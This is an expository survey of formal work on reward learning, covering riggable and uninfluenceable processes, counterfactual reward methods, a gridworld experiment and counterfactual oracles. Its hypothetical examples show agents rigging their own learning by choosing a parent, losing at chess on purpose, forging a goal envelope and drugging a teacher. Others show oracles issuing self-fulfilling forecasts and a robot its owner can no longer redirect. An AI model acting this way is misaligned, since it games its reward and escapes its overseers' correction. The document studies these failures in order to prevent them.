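Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a child who is deciding whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child can ask either the mother ($M$) or the father ($F$), but not both, and the parent will answer "banker" ($B$) or "doctor" ($D$). The child accepts the answer as final, adopting the banker reward function $R_B$ after $MB$ or $FB$ and the doctor reward function $R_D$ after $MD$ or $FD$. Banking is the easier way to earn reward, so $R_B$ gives 10 and $R_D$ gives 1 whatever happens.

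There are four possible environments. In $\mu_{BD}$, for example, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". In what follows, the learning rule stays fixed and only the child's prior over the four environments changes. This prior alone determines which definition the process meets.

**The parents always agree.** The child gives $\mu_{BB}$ and $\mu_{DD}$ a probability of one half each. Let $\eta$ assign $R_B$ to $\mu_{BB}$ and $R_D$ to $\mu_{DD}$. The environment determines the career before the child asks, and either parent's answer reveals it: "banker" means the child is in $\mu_{BB}$, where the reward is $R_B$, and "doctor" means the child is in $\mu_{DD}$, where the reward is $R_D$. The two sides of the definition are therefore equal on every history, so the process is uninfluenceable.

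**The parents' answers are independent.** Each environment has a probability of one quarter. Whichever parent the child asks, the answer is "banker" half the time, so the expected reward function is $\tfrac12(R_B + R_D)$ either way and the process is unriggable. To see that it is not uninfluenceable, suppose that some suitable $\eta$ exists. After $MB$ the child thinks $\mu_{BB}$ and $\mu_{BD}$ equally likely and is certain of $R_B$, so

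$$\tfrac12\big(P(R_B \mid \eta, \mu_{BB}) + P(R_B \mid \eta, \mu_{BD})\big) = 1.$$

No probability exceeds 1, so both must be 1, including $P(R_B \mid \eta, \mu_{BD})$. After $FD$ the child thinks $\mu_{DD}$ and $\mu_{BD}$ equally likely and is certain of $R_D$. By the same reasoning $P(R_D \mid \eta, \mu_{BD}) = 1$, so $P(R_B \mid \eta, \mu_{BD}) = 0$. This contradicts the first result, so no such $\eta$ exists. In a world where the parents would disagree, nothing determines the right career until the child chooses which parent to ask.

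**The parents are known to disagree.** The child is certain of $\mu_{BD}$. Asking the mother leads to $R_B$ and asking the father leads to $R_D$, so the process is riggable. An agent that maximises $V$ asks the mother, because that gives 10 rather than 1. Armstrong and colleagues say this is hardly learning, since the child picks its career by picking a parent.

In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey, who also worked on causal influence diagrams, compared unriggability and uninfluenceability to two measures of a medical treatment. A drug that helps half its patients and harms the other half equally has no average effect, though it affects every patient. Unriggability is like requiring that the decision have no average effect on the reward function, while uninfluenceability is like requiring that it have no effect in any individual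 case. When the parents answer independently, asking the father instead of the mother changes the career from banker to doctor in $\mu_{BD}$ and from doctor to banker in $\mu_{DB}$. These effects cancel only because the two worlds are equally likely.

In *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, a 2021 post, Armstrong upsets this balance by imagining that the child (here a robot) finds a parent's diary before asking. Suppose the mother's diary raises the chance that she will say "banker" to 0.8, while the father's chance stays at 0.5. Asking her is now worth $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 1 = 8.2$ and asking him 5.5, so the child has a reason to ask the parent more likely to say "banker". If the parents were certain to agree, the diary would raise both values to 8.2 and the child would have no reason to prefer either parent. Armstrong concludes that an unriggable but influenceable process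 will generally become riggable as soon as the agent can gather extra information.

### A chess player that changes sides

Independent parents do little harm, because an agent has no reason to prefer one parent's answers to the other's. Armstrong and colleagues also give an example in which an unriggable process goes badly wrong. An agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss decides its side. On heads it plays white and receives the reward function $R_{\text{white}}$, which is 1 if white wins and 0 otherwise. On tails it plays black and receives $R_{\text{black}} = 1 - R_{\text{white}}$. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions but not the sides. If it does, heads will mean that it plays white and is rewarded when white fails to win.

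Without the swap, the agent ends up with $R_{\text{white}}$ if the coin lands heads, and with the swap, if it lands tails. Both outcomes have probability one half, so the expected reward function is the same either way and the process is unriggable. But the agent should certainly make the swap, since losing a game of chess on purpose is far easier than winning one. Against an equal opponent, it might expect a reward of about 0.5 by playing to win and close to 1 by playing to lose.

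The definition of unriggable constrains how often the agent gets each reward function, but not which reward function it gets on which side. Given that the agent plays white, the swap changes the probability of $R_{\text{white}}$ from 1 to 0. Armstrong's stronger condition from the ultrasophisticated version of cake or death would forbid the swap, because that condition has to hold given any fact. *Uninfluenceable agents* similarly describes uninfluenceability as being unriggable with respect to all background information about the universe.

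### From unriggable back to uninfluenceable

The chess player and the independent parents show that an unriggable process need not be uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless prove a partial converse, their Theorem 4. If $\rho$ is unriggable for a prior $\xi$, there exist a set of environments $\mathcal{M}'$, a prior $\xi'$ over that set, and a learning process $\rho'$, such that

- $\xi'$ gives every observation the same probability as $\xi$ does, after every history and action;
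- $\rho'$ has the same expected reward function as $\rho$ after every complete history;
- $\rho'$ is uninfluenceable for $\xi'$.

The set $\mathcal{M}'$ can always be the set of all deterministic environments.

The 2021 post gives a light-hearted example of why this might be true. A ghost has an opinion on the child's career, and once the child has decided which parent to ask, the ghost possesses that parent and speaks through them. There are then only two environments, one for each opinion the ghost may hold, and the process is uninfluenceable because the child is learning about the ghost. In the original process, the mother would have said "banker" with probability $P(\mu_{BB}) + P(\mu_{BD})$, and because that process is unriggable, the father would have said so with the same probability. If the ghost favours banking with this probability too, all four histories are as likely as before.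 Armstrong adds that the parents might instead have agreed on an answer beforehand.

The ghost keeps the two careers and replaces the worlds. The proof in the 2020 paper instead constructs new reward functions. The construction starts from the child's initial average, $\tfrac12(R_B + R_D)$. Hearing "banker" from either parent moves this to $R_B$, a shift of $\tfrac12(R_B - R_D)$, and hearing "doctor" causes the opposite shift. For each environment, the construction adds up the shifts for *all* the questions that the child might ask there, including the one it will not ask. In $\mu_{BB}$ both answers are "banker", which gives

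$$\tfrac12(R_B + R_D) + 2 \times \tfrac12(R_B - R_D) = \tfrac32 R_B - \tfrac12 R_D.$$

In $\mu_{DD}$, the result is $\tfrac32 R_D - \tfrac12 R_B$. In the two environments where the parents disagree, the shifts cancel, so the result is $\tfrac12(R_B + R_D)$.

To check the result, let the child ask the mother and hear "banker". It now thinks $\mu_{BB}$ and $\mu_{BD}$ equally likely, so its expected reward function is

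$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac32 R_B - \tfrac12 R_D\right) + \tfrac12\left(\tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D\right) = R_B,$$

just as in the original process. If it asks the father and hears "doctor", the average over $\mu_{DD}$ and $\mu_{BD}$ is $R_D$. The remaining two histories work the same way. The father's unheard answer drops out because its possible shifts average to zero, which is the martingale property again. The general proof repeats this step for each turn.

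Unriggable and uninfluenceable learning are equivalent when the set of environments is large enough, but this condition can be hard to accept, because meeting it may require adding impossible environments. Armstrong and colleagues consider parents who write down their answers in advance, so that the child picks one parent to follow and then sees both answers. After the child has seen that the mother wrote "banker" and the father "doctor", it knows which of the four environments it is in. That environment would have to go with $R_B$ if the child had picked the mother and with $R_D$ if it had picked the father. To make the process uninfluenceable, the proof adds twelve impossible environments, in which the child's choice changes what its parents have *already written*. All sixteen are equally probable, and their oddities cancel out, so the child's observations are exactly as likely as before.

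The equivalence preserves the expected reward function after each history. Since $V$ depends on the learning process only through $e_\rho$, the old and new processes give every policy the same value and have the same optimal behaviour. The reward functions, however, can change completely. For example, neither parent proposed $\tfrac32 R_B - \tfrac12 R_D$, which penalises the child for anything the doctor function rewards. The choice is also not unique, and Armstrong and colleagues give an alternative that assigns $2R_B$ to $\mu_{BB}$, $2R_D$ to $\mu_{DD}$, and a reward of zero for everything when the parents disagree.

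The equivalence does not fix bad behaviour either. If the same construction is applied to the coin and the swap, ignoring the moves of the chess game, the enlarged set includes worlds in which the coin would land heads if the agent did nothing and tails if it made the swap. Both actions lead to $R_{\text{white}}$ in such a world, and the construction assigns that world the reward $\tfrac32 R_{\text{white}} - \tfrac12 R_{\text{black}}$. The new process is uninfluenceable, but its optimal policy is still to make the swap and lose on purpose. The earlier definition in *Uninfluenceable agents* was stricter, because it required the new model to match the old one on what would have happened otherwise, while Theorem 4 requires a match only on the probabilities of observations.

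Nobody can tell from an agent's behaviour alone whether its learning process is riggable. For any process $\rho$, riggable or not, one can define a single reward function $R^\rho(h_n) = \sum_R P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\,R(h_n)$, and an agent that maximises it acts exactly like one that maximises $V$. Armstrong and colleagues point out that one cannot deduce from $R^\rho$ whether $\rho$ is riggable. The definitions classify learning processes, and whether one judges the agent to be steering its learning depends on which part of $R^\rho$ one regards as the goal and which as evidence about the goal.

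### Losing by every standard

One sign of rigging can be recognized without deciding which reward function is right. In the earlier example, the child's mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". If asking the mother lowers the score by 1 under both reward functions, the scores are as follows.

| | Under $R_B$ | Under $R_D$ | Function the child learns | Score it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
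| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | $R_B$ | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | $R_D$ | 1 |

Asking the father is better by 1 under either reward function, but the child still asks the mother because it compares 9 with 1. Armstrong and colleagues say that policy A *sacrifices reward with certainty* to policy B when, under every reward function the process might learn, every possible outcome of A scores lower than every possible outcome of B. Their Proposition 6 is that an optimal agent with an unriggable learning process never follows such a policy.

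Suppose there are two reward functions, $R_B$ and $R_D$, and asking the father scores higher than asking the mother under both. For example, 9.5 might lie between the two scores under $R_B$, and 0.5 between the two under $R_D$. If the child would learn $R_B$ with the same probability $p$ whichever parent it asks, asking the father is worth more than $9.5p + 0.5(1-p)$ and asking the mother is worth less, so the child asks the father. In the table, asking the mother scores higher only because it raises $p$ from 0 to 1.

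A reader of *Why we want unbiased learning processes* had described a similar case. An agent can give a person heroin or ask whether they want to try it. If it gives the heroin, it sees the person's ecstasy and adopts a reward function that assigns 5 to giving and 7 to asking. If it asks, the person says no, and it adopts one that assigns $-1$ to giving and 1 to asking. Asking is better under both functions, but the agent gives the heroin because it scores each action by the function that action leads to, which makes giving worth 5 and asking worth 1.

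A riggable process does not always lead to such a sacrifice. Without the charge for asking the mother, the child still rigs its career, but it scores 10 under $R_B$ and 1 under $R_D$ whomever it asks, so it sacrifices nothing. By Theorem 7, a process is riggable if and only if one can relabel its reward functions, in a way that preserves weighted averages, so that the optimal policy sacrifices reward with certainty. Relabelling keeps the evidence and the rule for responding to it, and changes only the reward functions that the rule leads to. The charge for asking the mother is one such relabelling, because it subtracts 1 from both functions on the same histories.

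The theorem matters most to designers who want to reuse a learning procedure without knowing which goals it will be applied to. If the procedure is riggable, they have no guarantee that an agent will avoid choices that are bad according to every candidate goal. The proof doesn't show how often such choices would occur. It uses specially made reward functions that are zero everywhere except after two chosen actions, where they always differ by exactly 1, and nothing in it suggests that ordinary goals look like that. However, when Armstrong and colleagues trained an agent on a small gridworld version of the parents example, it did sacrifice reward in this way.

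### What an uninfluenceable process may learn

Whether a process is uninfluenceable depends on what the agent can do as well as on how it learns. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a program that gives users access to the secret parts of a forum if they know a password. The process is uninfluenceable if the program can only ask users for the password. But if the program can send users any message, then even with the same learning rule it has a reason to tell them the password while nominally asking for it, because it gets reward when they enter it correctly.

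An uninfluenceable agent also needs a suitable fact to learn. In the discussion under *Uninfluenceable agents*, a reader contrasted two views. An optimist would say that value learning should obviously treat people's values as a fact about the initial state, as inverse reinforcement learning already does. A pessimist would reply that people build their values by reflecting over time, so no complete fact exists at the start. The reader thought that narrow values, such as having a pleasant time now, probably exist at the start, but that preferences about the distant future probably don't exist in enough detail to act on. Another reader objected that values are implicit in the algorithm a person's brain runs, and that someone who did not already care about the result of reflection would have no reason to accept it. Armstrong replied that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is unbiased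 in principle but not in practice, and that almost all learning processes involving human interaction have such problems.

Even where a suitable fact exists, designers have to make the learning process depend on it. If the rule is to ask a parent, someone must define "asking" and "parent" in terms the agent can apply, a problem Armstrong and colleagues leave aside. *Learning and manipulating learning* shows how little the formal property helps. An agent meets two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth, and wants to know whether people prefer cake or death. It might carefully establish which guard is truthful before accepting his answer, but this process is riggable. If the truthful guard will probably say "cake" and death is easier to bring about, the agent can leave before it becomes sure, or use the delay to force him to say "death". It might instead ask a random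 guard at once and accept his answer. Armstrong counts this as proper learning because the answer narrows down the facts, although it leads to the wrong reward function half the time.

An uninfluenceable process can still always be wrong. In the example where the parents agree, $\eta$ could assign the doctor function to the world where both say "banker" and the banker function to the world where both say "doctor". The child would still learn a fact it cannot change, but would then do the opposite of what its parents advise.

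An uninfluenceable process also does not have to learn anything. Let $\eta$ assign the same reward function $R_0$ to every environment. The sum in the definition then gives $R_0$ a probability of 1 after every history, so a process that ignores all evidence and returns a constant reward function is uninfluenceable. A critic of the 2020 paper, commenting on *Learning and manipulating learning*, gave the example of a constant reward function that counts how often the agent's human teacher smiles. The agent cannot gain by changing what it will learn, but it can increase its reward by injecting the teacher with a drug that causes smiling.

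## Learning the reward that would have been given anyway, 2014 to 2020

In Bostrom's envelope example, an agent has to learn a fact that it cannot change. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to his 2014 book, in which people write down their values and hide the paper in an envelope, and the agent has to work out and pursue those values. *Superintelligence* (2020), a reader's summary of one chapter of the book, gives the goal as "Maximize the realization of the values described in the envelope." The agent cannot see the text at first, so it forms hypotheses about it, gives each a probability, and revises them as it learns more.

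An agent with this goal treats everything people say and do as evidence about the text, so it gains nothing by faking that evidence. *Superintelligence 21* compares two systems whose owner sometimes calls an action "friendly". A reinforcement learner rewarded for hearing the word gains by tricking the owner into saying it. A value learner uses the word as evidence about something hidden, so tricking the owner would only make that evidence less reliable.

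A commenter there objected that a machine cannot tell the owner's word from the truth behind it, so torturing the owner into saying "friendly" is a valid way to generalise from the training data. Another commenter replied that the owner's word makes an action a training example, but not an example of what the designers meant. The two commenters seem to have had different systems in mind. A system trained only to predict the word has no reason to distinguish it from the truth behind it. A system would have a reason if it already modelled the text in the envelope as separate from the owner's words, but its designers would have to give it that model.

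The envelope also records people's values only as they describe them on the day they write. If they forgot something, or learn something later, the agent will still pursue what they originally wrote.

### The same envelope at three times

Armstrong and colleagues return to the envelope in their 2020 paper. They first imagine telling a new agent to maximise the reward that somebody wrote inside the envelope an hour ago. If the agent properly obeys, its learning process is uninfluenceable, because nothing it does now can change what that person wrote. Even if it burned the paper or forged a new one, it would still be scored by the original text.

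They then change the instruction to specify the reward that will be in the envelope in an hour. This is highly riggable, since the agent can write its own reward. Their last version keeps the later time but specifies the reward that people would have written by then if they had never turned the agent on. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but the message carries no information about what people would otherwise have written, so the process is uninfluenceable again.

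Suppose the household robot's owner is equally likely to write "tidy" and "cook", with tidying worth 10 and a meal worth 1, as before. A robot that will be scored by whatever is in the envelope in an hour writes "tidy" itself and expects 10. A robot scored by what the owner would have written without it expects $0.5 \times 10 = 5$ from tidying, whether or not it forges the note. Finding out what the owner would have written, and doing that, is worth $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 1 = 5.5$, so the robot will give up as much as 0.5 of reward for the information.

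Armstrong first called the counterfactual method "stratification". An earlier post, *simplified explanation of stratification*, works through a similar case, in which people have written the agent's goal on a paper that the agent will check in an hour. According to the post, forgery can even be harmful from the agent's own point of view, because a future self that follows whatever is on the paper may then pursue the wrong goal.

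### Applying the idea to any learning process

The envelope is only an illustration. Armstrong and colleagues show how to turn *any* reward-learning process $\rho$ into an uninfluenceable one. The designers choose a default policy $\pi_0$. For each environment $\mu$, they ask which histories the default policy would lead to there, and what $\rho$ would conclude from each of them:

$$P(R \mid \eta_{\pi_0}, \mu) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi_0, \mu)\, P(R \mid h_n, \rho).$$

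The histories in this sum are hypothetical. The agent's actual history enters only when it works out which environment it is in:

$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho_{\pi_0}) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta_{\pi_0}, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi).$$

This fits the definition of uninfluenceable, with $\eta_{\pi_0}$ as the rule that assigns reward functions to environments. The agent's own policy does not appear in $\eta_{\pi_0}$, so its actions can only supply evidence about $\mu$.

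In the example of the child whose parents answer independently, suppose the default policy is to ask the mother. If the child asks the father and hears "doctor", the original process settles on the doctor function. The new process leaves the two careers equally probable, because the father's answer gives no information about the mother's. If the child knows in advance that the mother would say "banker", the new process settles on the banker function without the child asking anyone.

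*Learning and manipulating learning* describes the method using the two guards, one truthful and one lying. The agent's goal becomes what the truthful guard would have said if the agent had asked him immediately. The agent can take its time finding out which guard is truthful, and forcing him to say "death" in the meantime no longer changes the goal.

The construction also removes an agent's motive to randomise its own reward when people are slow to answer. Armstrong used this case in 2017 to explain why an unbiased agent may still need the counterfactual method. In the earlier example, each of the two jobs was worth 10 under its own reward function and nothing under the other. Suppose that waiting for the person's confirmation reduces the reward by 2. An agent that accepts the random draw as setting its reward expects 10 from drawing and 8 from waiting, so it draws. If waiting is the default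 policy, the agent learns nothing from the draw about what the person would have said, so it expects only 5 after drawing and still 8 after waiting. If waiting reduced the reward by 6, the agent would guess instead of waiting, but it would remain uncertain about which job the person wanted.

The formula can produce a useless reward because it averages over everything that could happen in an environment, including events whose outcome the agent has already seen. In the earlier chess example, the agent could swap its two reward functions before a coin toss decided its side. If the default is to leave them alone, and designers model the toss as one environment that produces heads half the time, the agent learns nothing about $\mu$ from seeing the coin. The formula then permanently gives it the reward $\tfrac12 R_{\text{white}} + \tfrac12 R_{\text{black}}$. Since $R_{\text{black}} = 1 - R_{\text{white}}$,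 this equals 0.5 however the game ends, and the agent has no reason to play well.

If they instead use two environments, one in which the coin will land heads and one in which it will land tails, the toss reveals which environment the agent is in. After heads, the agent knows it would have had $R_{\text{white}}$ without the swap, so it plays white to win whether or not it made the swap. Both versions are uninfluenceable and predict the same observations. *Simplified explanation of stratification* avoids this problem by assigning all randomness to background variables outside the agent's control, so that everything between the agent's action and the paper is deterministic.

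### The gridworld experiment

Armstrong and colleagues tested the method on a grid four squares wide and three high. The agent starts in the middle row, with its father one square to the west and its mother two squares to the east. Money worth 10 under the banker function is directly north of the start, and a stethoscope worth 1 under the doctor function is directly south. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1 under both functions. Entering a parent's square counts as asking, and the first answer settles the agent's reward function. If the agent asks nobody, it gives each function a probability of one half. An episode ends when the agent reaches the money or the stethoscope, walks into a wall, or has made ten moves.

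The experiment compares a standard agent, which uses this learning process unmodified, with a counterfactual agent whose default policy is to go east three times. That policy leads to the mother and then into the wall, so the counterfactual agent's goal is whatever the mother would say. Both agents learnt by Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the reward that follows each action in each situation and adjusts it after every try. Armstrong and colleagues ran each set-up 1,000 times. They stipulated that the mother's answer was correct and judged both agents by it.

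| What the parents would say | Standard agent | Its own expected score | Its score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent | Its expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | Takes the money at once | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope at once | 0.9 |
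| Independent answers | Asks the father, then obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | Asks the mother, then obeys | 5.0 |
| Always the same answer | Asks the father, then obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | Asks the father, then obeys | 5.2 |

When the parents are certain to disagree, the standard agent walks to its mother and back to hear an answer it could have predicted, because its learning process gives the banker function full weight only if her answer is in the history. The detour takes four extra moves, which reduce the reward by 0.4 under either function.

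When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent avoids them. If it asked, it would be committed to a stethoscope worth 1, but if it doesn't ask, it expects $0.5 \times 10 - 0.1 = 4.9$ from taking the money. This is the cake or death problem again, now in an agent that learnt the behaviour by trial and error. By the mother's answer the money is worth nothing, so the agent's actual reward is $-0.1$, the penalty for one move.

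When the parents' answers are independent, the standard agent asks its father because he is nearer. It scores 9.7 if both parents would say "banker" and 0.7 if both would say "doctor". In the two cases where they disagree, it fetches the wrong thing and scores −0.3. Its average is 2.45, lower than the 4.9 it would have averaged, by the mother's answer, if it had taken the money without asking anyone. The counterfactual agent makes the longer trip to ask the mother, which gains it only 0.1 over going straight to the money. Both agents were slow to learn their best policies.

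If the parents always agree, the two learning processes are the same. The counterfactual agent asks its father even though its default policy is to ask its mother, because his answer reveals hers. The default policy determines what the agent tries to find out, and the agent can use whichever method is easiest.

These results depend heavily on the stipulation about the mother. If the father's answer had been the correct one in the independent case, the standard agent would have scored 5.2 and the counterfactual agent 2.25. The experiment also supplied the counterfactual reasoning. The agents' situations were the twelve squares combined with three possible beliefs (banker, doctor or undecided), and the rules for moving between beliefs were given. The experiment therefore shows how agents behave once they have the right beliefs about what the mother would say, but not how a system would form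 such beliefs about real people.

### Correcting the average instead

An appendix to the paper describes another repair, which works by algebra. It leaves the original learning process running and adds a correction after each action, so that no action can shift the expected reward function. If the agent takes action $a$ after history $h_m$, the correction is

$$T(h_m a) = e_{\rho_m}(h_m, \pi_0, \xi) - \sum_{o} P(o \mid h_m a, \xi)\, e_\rho(h_m a o, \pi_0, \xi).$$

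The first term is the reward function the agent expected before acting, including all earlier corrections and assuming it follows the default policy from then on. The sum is the reward function the original process would lead it to expect after the action. The repair adds the difference $T$, which is itself a reward function, to every reward function the process reaches after $a$. The expected reward function is then the same before and after every action, which makes the process unriggable.

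Armstrong and colleagues give an example with a side effect, which is easiest to see with the household robot. Suppose that the robot can skip the question, in which case the original process settles on $R_{\text{tidy}}$, or ask its owner, who is equally likely to say "tidy" and "cook". Skipping the question is the default policy, so the robot starts with $R_{\text{tidy}}$. Asking would lower this to $\tfrac12 R_{\text{tidy}} + \tfrac12 R_{\text{cook}}$ on average, so the correction for asking is $\tfrac12(R_{\text{tidy}} - R_{\text{cook}})$. After "tidy" the robot has

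$$\tfrac32 R_{\text{tidy}} - \tfrac12 R_{\text{cook}},$$

and after "cook" it has $\tfrac12 R_{\text{tidy}} + \tfrac12 R_{\text{cook}}$. The two average to $R_{\text{tidy}}$, as they must.

If the owner says "tidy", the robot thus counts a meal as a loss. If the owner says "cook", the robot values a tidy house at 5 and a meal at 0.5, so it still tidies. If asking were the default policy, the correction for asking would be zero and the robot would do what its owner said.

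*The best value indifference method so far*, a forerunner of this repair, corrects the probabilities of the reward functions. A large correction can push a probability below zero or above one. The post suggests either accepting negative weights, which still define a reward function that an agent can maximise, or moving to the nearest valid probabilities with the right average. Under the second option, the household robot would ignore its owner, because valid probabilities can average to certainty about tidying only if the robot is certain after either answer.

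The method has an advantage over one of Armstrong's earlier versions of indifference, in which an agent could arrange to receive a certain reward function only if it won a lottery, and then act as though winning were as likely as that function had been beforehand. Under the corrected probabilities, an agent that initially gives the function a probability of one half and has one chance in a million of winning becomes certain of the function if it wins and stays very close to one half if it loses, so its bets remain accurate. The post acknowledges that corrections can accumulate until the agent's reward function differs from the one people now want it to have. But it argues that the agent will usually do better when people agree with its reward function, which gives it a reason not to steer them away from it. It also argues that any later manipulation to restore agreement would, on average,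 only undo what the agent had done before.

Correcting the average does not stop the chess player from losing on purpose. Swapping the functions leaves their average unchanged, so $T$ is zero and the agent still swaps them. The counterfactual method prevents this, provided the coin is modelled as a fact to discover. But the agent must then also work out what would have happened in each environment under the default policy, and somebody has to choose that policy.

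### Who chooses the default policy?

The designers choose the default policy, and the formula works with any policy. In 2017 Armstrong saw two natural options: the agent could do nothing, as if switched off, or follow a policy meant only to learn the reward function.

Inaction is an attractive default policy because an inactive agent manipulates nobody, but it may also mean that nobody gives any feedback. In the gridworld, a default policy that visited neither parent would leave both careers at one half in every environment. The counterfactual agent would then take the money every time, even if it met its mother on the way and heard her say "doctor". Switching a system off can also change what people do. Its programmers might spend the hour looking for the fault and never write anything in the envelope. *Simplified explanation of stratification* therefore suggests that the hypothetical could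 be that something else prevents people from turning the agent on, so that the agent does not have to reason about its own inaction.

A policy that only learns would collect far more feedback, but it might do so by terrible means. The same post considers a policy that dissects people to learn their preferences, and argues that the real agent need not follow it. If the preferences found by dissection would clearly condemn dissection, the agent will leave people intact and try to deduce what dissection would have revealed. This resolves the worry about the agent's conduct, as long as dissection would yield sensible preferences.

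Counterfactual reward learning doesn't help if the hypothetical feedback would itself be distorted. If the household robot's default policy is to ask the leading question from the first section, 90 owners in 100 would answer "tidy", although only 50 want tidying. The counterfactual robot can't gain by pressuring owners, but its goal is the answer each owner would have given to the leading question. If it predicts those answers correctly, it will tidy for 40 owners who want a meal, without needing to ask them.

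Everitt and colleagues propose a default policy of limited ability, perhaps trained in an isolated simulation to a reasonable but subhuman level. Such a policy should be too weak to manipulate people much, so the feedback it would have received can be trusted. But people would have commented only on what the weak policy did, so if a capable agent finds an exploit that the default policy would never have found, the hypothetical feedback contains no correction for it.

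How much the choice matters also depends on what the agent is trying to learn. In the discussion under *Uninfluenceable agents*, a reader distinguished narrow values about the present from ambitious values about the distant future. Armstrong replied that an agent would learn much the same narrow values in many counterfactual situations, but the ambitious values it learned would depend heavily on the details of the situation.

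### When the two worlds come apart

An agent can observe only the actual world, but its goal depends on the hypothetical one. People may also change their minds between the agent's start and when the hypothetical feedback would have been given. *simplified explanation of stratification* separates two such cases. The counterfactual agent takes the change into account if people would have changed their minds anyway, but not if they did so because they saw the agent behaving badly, since without the agent there would have been no bad behaviour to see. A limitation acknowledged in the post is that a causal graph alone probably cannot distinguish learning from an agent, which is legitimate, from manipulation by it, which is not.

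A reader of the post proposed that an agent helps people learn about their values if it brings them sooner to the final view they would have reached without its interference. After talking to Armstrong, the reader realised that Armstrong had meant something stronger, in which the agent's actions would change the final view for the better. The reader was not sure that this was desirable.

Even if people never change their minds about the agent, their actual words gradually become worse evidence of what they would have said without it. Suppose that the household robot's owner says "cook", and that this matches what the owner would have said in the hypothetical world with probability $q$. Tidying is then worth $10(1-q)$ to the robot and cooking $q$, so it cooks only if

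$$q > \tfrac{10}{11} \approx 0.91.$$

On the first day $q$ may be close to 1. Years later, after the robot has changed how the household lives, $q$ may be well below 0.91, and the robot will then tidy regardless of what its owner says. It would be following its goal correctly, but its owner could no longer redirect it by speaking to it.

There are two partial replies. Everitt and colleagues note that a counterfactual agent has a reason to keep people's actual feedback informative, because it needs that feedback to predict the hypothetical feedback. So the robot has a reason not to confuse its owner, though it will weigh this against everything else it could gain. Designers could also set an early date, such as an hour after the start, before the worlds have had time to diverge. The agent would keep learning about that date for as long as it ran, but it would miss any later change of mind,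 which is also the weakness of Bostrom's envelope.

Another approach is to define the hypothetical world by an event that could really happen, such as a random failure that stops the agent from starting. The agent would then predict what people would write given that failure. Commenting on *Un-manipulable counterfactuals*, a 2015 post by Armstrong, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that conditioning on extremely improbable events can lead to strange beliefs. Suppose that, according to the agent's records, the failure occurs once in a billion starts, but the agent assigns a probability of one in a million to the possibility that the records are wrong and the failure occurs half the time. Given a failure, the agent would conclude by Bayes' rule that its records are wrong with a probability of about 99.8%, and it would base its predictions of what people would write on that belief.

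## An oracle scored only when nobody reads its answer, 2017 to 2021

A random failure that stops an agent from starting is awkward to arrange. With a system that only answers questions, which researchers call an *oracle*, the designers can take the milder step of hiding one of its answers. An oracle's answers still change the world, because people act on what they read.

A program that labels photographs can't influence the labels it is scored against, because people wrote them without seeing its answers, but a program that forecasts share prices may be able to raise its score by influencing the prices. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, imagine one that predicts a share will be worth nothing in a week. If enough people trust the forecast, the company may quickly go bankrupt, and the program gets full reward for accuracy.

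Suppose an oracle answers with a number $a$, the outcome is $Y$, and the oracle pays a penalty of $(a - Y)^2$. If people read $a$, let $f(a)$ be the average outcome that follows and $v(a)$ its variance, a measure of how widely the outcome scatters around that average. The expected penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a-Y)^2\big] = \big(a - f(a)\big)^2 + v(a).$$

The oracle can lower $(a - f(a))^2$ by choosing an answer that brings about the outcome it predicts, and it can lower $v(a)$ by choosing one that makes the world easier to predict. The forecast of bankruptcy does both, because it brings about the bankruptcy and the price of a worthless share hardly moves. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* warns that attempts to make the world more predictable can be very dangerous even when no answer makes itself exactly true.

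A question often has several self-confirming answers. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, describes a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, when her investors will also read the answer. If the oracle announces 0.1, the investors hold back and the chance becomes 0.1. If it announces 0.9, the chance becomes 0.9. An answer of 0.8 is also self-confirming, but unstable. Under the squared penalty, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0, the average penalty for a self-confirming probability $p$ is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.16 for 0.8 and 0.09 for both 0.1 and 0.9. Accuracy therefore gives the oracle no reason to prefer 0.9 to 0.1, and whatever determines its choice between them also determines the startup's chance of success.

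### Question, answer, erasure

Armstrong and O'Rorke's 2017 design, the *counterfactual oracle*, pays for accuracy only when the answer can't have influenced anybody. It works as follows.

1. Someone asks a question whose answer a program will be able to check by a set date, such as a company's profit next year.
2. The oracle produces an answer, which nobody sees yet.
3. A random device determines whether an *erasure event* takes place.
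4. If it does, the answer stays hidden from everyone. The program waits for the outcome, compares it with the answer and rewards the oracle automatically.
5. If it does not, people read the answer, and the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down.

Let $I_E$ be 1 if the erasure event $E$ happens and 0 otherwise. The reward is

$$R = I_E \, S(a, Y),$$

where $S$ is a *proper scoring rule*, a payment whose expected value is highest when the predictor reports its true expectation. The negative of the squared penalty is one such rule. Substituting it gives

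$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid a] = -P(E)\,\mathbb{E}\big[(a-Y)^2 \mid E\big] = -P(E)\Big(\big(a - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid E]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(Y \mid E)\Big).$$

This looks like the earlier formula, but $f(a)$ and $v(a)$ have become $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid E]$ and $\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid E)$, which don't depend on $a$, because in an erasure event nobody has seen $a$. The oracle can no longer choose an answer that moves the average or narrows the spread. The best it can do is to set

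$$a = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid E],$$

which is the outcome it expects if nobody reads the answer. The probability of erasure multiplies the whole expression, so it makes no difference to which answer is best, although rare erasures leave a system that learns from its scores with little to learn from.

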